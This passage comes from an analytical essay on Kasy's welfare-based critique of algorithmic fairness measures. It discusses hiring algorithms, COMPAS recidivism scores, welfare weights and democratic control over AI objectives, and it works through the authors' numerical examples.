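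- **Network recommendations:** A social network that suggests contacts on the basis of existing connections favours people who are already well connected, and can make networks more racially segregated.
- **Algorithmic pricing:** Women and disadvantaged minorities may be less able to move for work. An algorithm that learns this can offer them lower wages, because they are less likely to leave, or charge them higher prices.

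Kasy also lists distorted measures of merit, as in the hospital case, although those are arguably a form of predictive bias.

### Discrimination across several decisions

Kasy says little about structural discrimination. In a footnote, he cites *Sociological Perspectives on Racial Discrimination*, in which Small and Pager (2020) urge economists to study institutional discrimination, where an organization's rules or the law disadvantage a group even if nobody now decides to discriminate. Kasy comments that their broader idea of discrimination "arguably approximates" inequality of welfare. But institutional discrimination is only one possible cause of that inequality. The same gap in welfare between two groups could result from a hiring rule or from an event that no institution controlled, and the remedies would differ. In *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, a survey that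 Kasy also cites, Onuchic (2022) covers economic theories of discriminatory institutions but says that they do not capture much of what sociologists mean.

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) gives a more precise account. It defines direct discrimination as a decision-maker treating people with the same visible attributes differently because of their group. Systemic discrimination arises when discrimination in other decisions has already made those attributes unequal. An earlier version of the paper illustrates systemic discrimination with the American case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school diploma for internal transfers and applied the rule to everyone, so it did not discriminate directly. But discrimination in schooling had left fewer Black employees with diplomas, and the diploma had no bearing on their ability to do the jobs.

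Bohren and colleagues also measured how such effects build up by sending American automotive firms fictitious applications with names that signalled race. Among applicants without experience, those with distinctively White names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback. The gap was only 4 points among applicants with experience, which would make discrimination look fairly mild in an ordinary audit. But experience raised the chance of a callback by 10 points, and discrimination in the first round of applications made it harder for Black applicants to get experience. In their October 2024 draft, Bohren and colleagues estimated that this indirect effect made up about half of all discrimination in the second round.

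This approach explains inequality while keeping the idea of equal qualifications. Researchers must choose the point at which they consider two people equally qualified. If they choose current merit, total discrimination is the gap in treatment between people of the same merit, as in equal error rates. If they treat everyone as equally qualified, it is the gap in selection rates that demographic parity forbids. An earlier point of comparison captures more past discrimination, so the approach answers part of Kasy's complaint about merit, and it can show a policymaker where to intervene. However, it still measures how decision-makers treat people rather than how that treatment affects their welfare, and a callback may matter much more to one applicant than to another.

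### Racial gaps in 4 million applications

The largest study of hiring algorithms in use shows that current data fall far short of what a welfare evaluation needs. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics, which asks applicants to play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. An algorithm compares each applicant's play with that of the employer's current staff and recommends applicants who score above 0.5.

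Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the 80% rule. But averages over many jobs can hide gaps in some of them. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of them, meaning a statistically significant gap that failed the 80% rule. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants (39,986). The figures cover only the minority of applicants who reported their race.

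Selection rates alone do not measure merit or welfare. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the algorithms predicted performance, so they could not test predictive parity or equal error rates. They also did not know whom the employers hired. Without data on later earnings or other outcomes, it is impossible to calculate how much the gaps in selection rates reduce welfare. Even with such data, the fixed cutoff of 0.5 would cause problems, because applicants with identical game results get the same recommendation for a given job.

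They also found that, among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation for any of them, more than would happen if the decisions were independent. Applicants' game results carry over to new applications for 330 days, so a person who does badly for one employer tends to do badly for others. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. This bears on welfare because the harm of one rejection depends on the chance of success elsewhere, which a model with a single employer has to take as given.

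### Fairness constraints that harm patients

Other critics have also judged fairness measures by their consequences, and some reject measures that Kasy does not reject. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) examined diabetes screening with data on 18,000 Americans. They assumed that screening helps patients whose risk is above 1.5% and leaves others worse off. On that basis, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients should be screened. To achieve demographic parity while screening 85% of each group, doctors would have to screen White patients with a risk of only about 1% and turn away Asian patients with a risk of up to about 2.5%, which would make some people in both groups worse off.

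Equalizing error rates had similar effects. Hiding race from the algorithm did too, because people of different races with the same age and body mass index have different risks. Without information on race, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from.

These results fit the welfare paradigm, but they favour treating people according to M, which concerns the patient's own health here, as it does in the hospital case. The argument does not carry over to hiring, since a job applicant gains from being hired whether or not the employer profits. The answer also changes in medicine and public services when resources are scarce. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of free rides to court in Boston, where Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse. Offering rides to equal shares of Black and White defendants would cost more per ride and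 prevent fewer missed hearings, so someone has to decide how much to value racial balance against those losses.

### Who should count for more

The most obvious objection to the welfare paradigm is that people disagree about which welfare weights to use. Kasy explains what the weights do but not how to choose them. The choice can matter a great deal, even between two goals that both reflect a concern for equality. In the lending data that Gupta and colleagues studied, separate cutoffs for each group could bring the worse-off group close to the best result it could achieve while the lender kept about 98% of its maximum benefit. Eliminating the welfare gap between groups left the lender with less than 75%.

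One reply is that every method involves a choice of weights. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that an algorithm trained to be as accurate as possible implicitly treats every correct prediction as equally valuable, whoever benefits from it. The welfare paradigm at least makes the weights explicit, but people can still overlook a disputed choice of which outcome to weight. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, apply group-specific weights to the outcomes of the people selected, and show that a fair-minded planner should change the cutoffs and leave the prediction method alone. In their hiring example, the outcome is productivity, so the planner places more value on the productivity of disadvantaged workers and does not consider how much a job would improve their lives.

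### Wrongs that do not lower welfare

Discrimination may also be wrong whatever its effect on welfare. An employer might reject every Black applicant because of prejudice, in a labour market where all of them immediately find equally good jobs. Y¹ equals Y⁰ for each of them, so there is no harm under the formula. A defender of the welfare paradigm could include humiliation in Y, but the applicants may never learn why the employer rejected them, and the treatment would still seem wrong. The fairness paradigm explains this case better.

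In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) raises concerns that neither paradigm handles well. Jailing people before trial because of a predicted crime may be unjust even if the predictions treat racial groups alike, since the state may owe every defendant something better. People accused of welfare fraud by an automated system need a way to appeal, whatever the average outcome. Narayanan also doubts that many hiring tools work at all, and argues that making applicants perform for a machine demeans them. He wants researchers to study whole organizations and their procedures, whereas Kasy's formula evaluates one selection rule at a time.

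### From welfare to law

Kasy deliberately leaves legal strategy aside, which makes his proposal harder to put into practice. An American employer who hired by race to equalize welfare, as the equation Y = D − A would require, would risk liability for disparate treatment. Selection rates have been more useful in court than welfare estimates are likely to be, because a gap in those rates can be enough to start an investigation without evidence about the applicants' quality or later lives.

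Rambachan and colleagues propose that regulators require firms to disclose their data, training procedures and decision rules, but let the algorithms use any feature that predicts the outcome. In their model this eliminates discrimination, but only because firms and regulators agree on which outcome matters. Kasy's central complaint is that employers and the people they reject often disagree about this. Disclosure would still help evaluate an algorithm's effect on welfare, since the evaluator needs to know which features it used.

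## How the essay fits with Kasy's other work on fairness

Much of the essay's argument first appeared in Kasy's 2021 paper with the computer scientist Rediet Abebe. Kasy and Abebe compare three ways of judging an algorithm: by its fairness, its effect on inequality, and who has the power to set its goal. The essay develops the first two, and Kasy returned to the third in a separate paper and then in a book.

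### Three charges and three hiring examples

Kasy and Abebe make three charges against predictive parity and similar measures:

- The measures legitimize any inequality that merit explains, wherever the differences in merit came from.
- They consider only how the algorithm treats people, and ignore inequality in the wider population that unequal treatment might offset. Kasy and Abebe call this narrow bracketing.
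- They compare groups, so they overlook inequality within a group. Here Kasy and Abebe draw on intersectional critics such as Kimberlé Crenshaw.

For each charge, they construct a case in which hiring becomes fairer by predictive parity while people's outcomes become more unequal.

The case about merit concerns better prediction. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 70 are productive in group 0 and 50 in group 1. The wage is 0.4 of what a productive worker brings in. An employer who sees only each applicant's group expects a merit of 0.7 for group 0 and 0.5 for group 1. Both exceed the wage, so the employer hires all 200. Predictive parity fails because 70% of the hires from group 0 are productive, compared with 50% from group 1.

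A new algorithm then identifies the productive applicants perfectly. The employer hires only those 120 people, and predictive parity holds. Profit rises from 40 to 72 times a productive worker's output. But 80 people lose their jobs, 50 of them from group 1. If welfare is 1 with a job and 0 without, average welfare falls from 1 to 0.6 and its variance rises from 0 to 0.24. Hiring rates, which were equal, are now 50% for group 1 and 70% for the other group.

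This result depends on the wage. At a wage of 0.6, an employer who sees only group membership hires everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. Perfect prediction then raises the number of hires from 100 to 120 and narrows the gap in hiring rates from 100 percentage points to 20. Kasy repeats in the 2024 essay that better prediction "increases the inequality of treatment", but in the model better prediction can also reduce that inequality.

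To illustrate narrow bracketing, Kasy and Abebe consider the end of affirmative action. Half of each group is productive, the employer can tell who is productive, and the wage is between 0 and 1. At first the employer receives a subsidy of 1 for every hire from group 1, which makes hiring anyone from that group profitable. When the subsidy ends, the employer hires only productive applicants. A person's welfare is Y = (1 − A) + D, where A is their group and D is 1 if they are hired and 0 if not, so members of group 0 start 1 ahead and a job adds 1 for anyone.

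| Applicants (a quarter of the total each) | Welfare with the subsidy | Welfare without it |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Group 0, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Group 1, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Group 1, unproductive | 1 | 0 |

With the subsidy, half of the hires from group 1 and all of the hires from group 0 are productive. Without it, all hires from both groups are productive, so hiring is fair by predictive parity. But average welfare falls from 1.25 to 1, its variance rises from 3/16 (3/4 × 0.25² + 1/4 × 0.75²) to 1/2, and the gap between the groups' averages doubles from 0.5 to 1. The calculation leaves out whoever pays for the subsidy. Kasy makes the same assumption about welfare in the 2024 essay's equation, Y = D − A, except that everyone's welfare is lower by 1.

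The remaining example, about a law that requires predictive parity, also works with eight applicants and a wage of 0.7. The four in group 1 have merits of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the four in group 0 have merits of 1, 1, 2 and 2. The employer hires everyone except the applicant with a merit of 0, so average merit among hires is 2 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 0. To comply with the law at the smallest loss of profit, the employer rejects the two people in group 0 with a merit of 1 and loses 0.6. Kasy and Abebe assume that welfare is M + D, so more productive people start out better off. The two rejected applicants were already the worst off in group 0, and the overall variance of welfare rises from about 1.2 to 1.6.

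The employer could also comply by hiring the applicant with a merit of 0. Average merit among hires would then be 1.5 in both groups, and the variance of welfare would fall to 0.75, but the employer would lose 0.7 in profit instead of 0.6. Inequality therefore increases because the employer can choose the cheapest way to comply, and predictive parity itself does not require the increase.

### Jail time under three versions of COMPAS

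Kasy and Abebe also tested their argument on ProPublica's data on COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. D = 1 means a score above 4, which COMPAS classes as medium or high risk. M is whether the defendant reoffended within two years, and Y is days in jail, so a higher Y is worse here. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. One lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every White defendant's by a point. The other predicted perfectly, giving a 10 to everyone who went on to reoffend and a 1 to everyone else.

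To estimate jail time under the alternatives, they used a causal forest, a machine learning method that estimates how a treatment's effect varies with people's features. The features were race, sex, age, juvenile and adult criminal record, and charge severity.

| | Race-adjusted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants scoring above 4 | 49% | 59% | 52% |
| White defendants scoring above 4 | 47% | 35% | 40% |
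| Reoffending among Black defendants scoring above 4 | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Reoffending among White defendants scoring above 4 | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean jail time, Black defendants (days) | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Mean jail time, White defendants (days) | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
| Racial gap in mean jail time (days) | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Interquartile range of jail time, all defendants (days) | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

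From left to right, the scores come closer to predictive parity. The gap in reoffending between Black and White defendants with scores above 4 shrinks from 12 percentage points to 4 and then to zero. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality increases at each step, both between and within racial groups. But in their own figures, the racial gap in jail time falls slightly from the actual scores to perfect prediction, from 23.5 days to 23. The relative gap falls more, with Black defendants' average jail time 80% longer than White defendants' under the actual scores and 54% longer under perfect prediction.

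Inequality among all defendants does grow at that step, with the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of defendants) more than doubling. Some of this may come from the design of the scenario. The share of defendants scoring above 4 hardly changes, yet average jail time for all defendants rises from 44 to 57 days, probably in part because everyone now has either the highest or the lowest possible score. Kasy and Abebe report the spread only for all defendants together, so the figures do not directly show inequality within each racial group.

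The race-adjusted scores illustrate Kasy's point in the essay that equal selection rates need not produce equal welfare. Nearly equal shares of Black and White defendants score above 4, but a 12-day gap in jail time remains.

All the jail-time estimates depend on the assumption that, among defendants with the same recorded features, the score is unrelated to anything else that affects jail time. Kasy and Abebe call this a strong assumption, and in slides for a 2021 talk they described it as "Not credible, but useful for illustration". It would fail if, for example, higher scores went to defendants whose offences were worse in ways the data do not record. The study therefore shows how to make such a comparison, but provides little evidence of how many days a different score would add or remove. It also counts only defendants' time in jail. Someone who cares about the victims of crimes that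 detention might prevent could prefer perfect prediction despite the wider spread.

### Welfare weights as a measure of power

Fairness and welfare both concern the people subject to a decision. Kasy and Abebe also ask who makes the decision, that is, who owns the data and who chooses the algorithm and its goal. They propose to measure power by finding the welfare weights that would justify a given decision rule.

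Suppose a planner values each extra unit of welfare for people with features x at ω(x), and selecting anyone costs w. Selection is then worthwhile when the weighted gain exceeds the cost. If an actual rule selects people with features x, it is optimal only if

ω(x) > w / E[Y¹ − Y⁰ ∣ X = x].

If the rule rejects them, the inequality reverses. If it selects them with some probability between 0 and 1, the two sides are equal.

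Suppose a place on a training course costs £2,000 and would raise later earnings by £4,000 for one kind of applicant and £1,000 for another. Admitting only those who gain £1,000 is justified only if their weight is above 2 and the weight of the rejected applicants is below 0.5, so a pound for those admitted must count for more than four times as much as a pound for those rejected. Equal weights would justify admitting only those who gain £4,000.

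Kasy and Abebe treat these weights as one measure of people's effective social power. But in hiring, a high weight may only mean that a worker is profitable. An employer might hire a productive migrant who gains little from the job and has no influence over the firm, and that worker would still get a high weight. The formula also has no term for the employer's welfare, so it cannot measure the power of the person who set the goal.

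### Auditing the wider effects of an algorithm

The 2021 paper also sets out an audit procedure. The auditor first chooses a measure of individual welfare, a measure of inequality, and the population of interest, which can be much larger than the group the algorithm decides about. The next step is to calculate each person's influence on the inequality measure. For the variance, this is (Y − E[Y])² − Var(Y), which is large for people far from the average. The auditor then estimates n(x), the effect of selection on that influence for people with features x, and works out how much a new rule would change each person's chance of selection, Δd(x). The effect on inequality is approximately

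α · average of [Δd(X) · n(X)],

where α is the share of the whole population that the algorithm decides about. If a hiring algorithm handles 2% of a region's workers and the average in the formula is 0.1, the new rule adds about 0.002 to the variance of welfare in the region.

This approximation is reliable only for small changes. The formula in the 2024 essay also holds for large changes, but it covers only job applicants. The earlier procedure therefore addresses the charge of narrow bracketing better, since an auditor can use it to estimate how an algorithm changes inequality in a whole population, most of whom may never have applied.

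### What the essay kept and left out

The essay keeps the contrast between fairness and welfare, and its conclusion briefly mentions the examples of better prediction and affirmative action. Its main formal addition is Proposition 2, which extends the 2021 paper's result for perfect prediction to nearly perfect decisions. The essay also discusses bias as one possible cause of unequal welfare, and allows an evaluator to give some weight to profit.

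Kasy left out the COMPAS study and reduced the analysis of power to remarks such as the one that fairness encodes "the interests of capital owners". Without that analysis, the essay's argument has a gap. A welfare evaluation might show that the company in Kasy's opening scenario should promote Lakisha and Jamal, but a profit-maximizing company would have no reason to act on it.

In his teaching, Kasy has stayed closer to the 2021 paper. His slides for an Oxford course, *Fairness and machine learning* (Kasy, 2026), include the three charges, the COMPAS figures and the same warning about their central assumption. He calls the choice of decision-maker the "elephant in the room". He cites the paper with Abebe but not the 2024 essay, and states the result about profit and fairness in its original form, with perfect prediction as an explicit condition.

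The slides also draw finer distinctions between fairness measures than the essay does. Kasy says that equal error rates share all three limitations of predictive parity, while demographic parity, conditional statistical parity and individual fairness share only some of them. The essay groups the last two with the measures under which merit justifies unequal treatment.

### Who sets the objective

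Kasy took up the question of power in *The Political Economy of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2023. In the 2024 version, he argues that firms exist to maximize profit, so appeals to the ethics of managers and engineers can achieve only what is compatible with profit. In his view, pressure has to come from outside, for instance through strikes, boycotts, lawsuits or regulation. He wants the people affected by automated decisions to have democratic control over the objectives of those decisions, partly because this should improve welfare and partly because he values self-determination for its own sake. The final version (2026) is a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Algorithmic Governance and the Law*.

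The paper repeats the three charges against fairness and adds that Becker's idea of discrimination rests on an "implicitly libertarian" framework. The label does not fit well, because Kasy defines libertarian approaches as those that accept any outcome of private property, contracts and voluntary exchange. By that definition, an owner who refuses to hire Black workers out of prejudice does nothing unjust, whereas predictive parity is meant to detect this kind of behaviour.

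Kasy also claims there that affirmative action and other compensatory measures are "always bad for fairness". This is true in the subsidy example, where the employer is not prejudiced. But suppose a prejudiced employer demands 0.2 more merit from Black applicants than from White ones. A subsidy of 0.2 for each Black hire would cancel the prejudice and bring hiring closer to being based on merit.

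*The Means of Prediction* (Kasy 2025) is a whole book about control over the objectives of AI. The title refers to the resources needed to build AI: data, computing infrastructure, expertise and energy. Kasy argues that whoever controls these resources chooses what AI systems maximize. In one of his examples, which closely resembles the essay's promotion case, an algorithm that chooses people for job interviews rules out candidates likely to have care duties.

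On fairness, the book restates the essay's central argument. Kasy writes that if a hiring algorithm chooses a man over a woman, economists and computer scientists often call this bias only if hiring the woman would have been more profitable. He calls this view an "ideological obfuscation", but says that algorithmic bias is "real and insidious". To identify it, he would ask who gains or loses from a system and whose objectives it maximizes. The essay's welfare paradigm covers the first question, and the book adds the second from the 2021 paper.

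In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), an inequality research centre in New York, Kasy described how democratic control might work. The law could require anyone who runs an automated decision system to disclose its objective. Councils of randomly selected citizens could then debate that objective and perhaps make binding changes to it. In the promotion case, the company would have to disclose that it selects for predicted contribution to profit, and a council could decide how much weight to give to the welfare of employees with care duties.

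Disclosing the objective would not reveal everything that matters for fairness. *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* (Tao 2026), a review of the book, objects that a system may rely on hidden proxies or spurious correlations that its stated objective does not reveal. The company's objective, for instance, includes neither race nor care duties. An audit of outcomes could still show that Black employees lost out, but finding out why would require a closer examination of the algorithm.

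Tao also argues that the framework suits predictive systems better than generative ones, which produce text and images and can influence how citizens form their views. This limitation matters more for the democratic debate that is supposed to set the objectives than for hiring or bail, where there is a definite decision to evaluate.

Democratic control raises a further difficulty for racial inequality in particular. In a country where most people are White, a randomly selected council will usually have a White majority that can outvote the minority. If the council's members gave little weight to Black employees' welfare, the company could adopt a democratically approved objective that widens the racial gap. The outcome would depend on the council members' welfare weights, or on legal protections that limit what they can decide.
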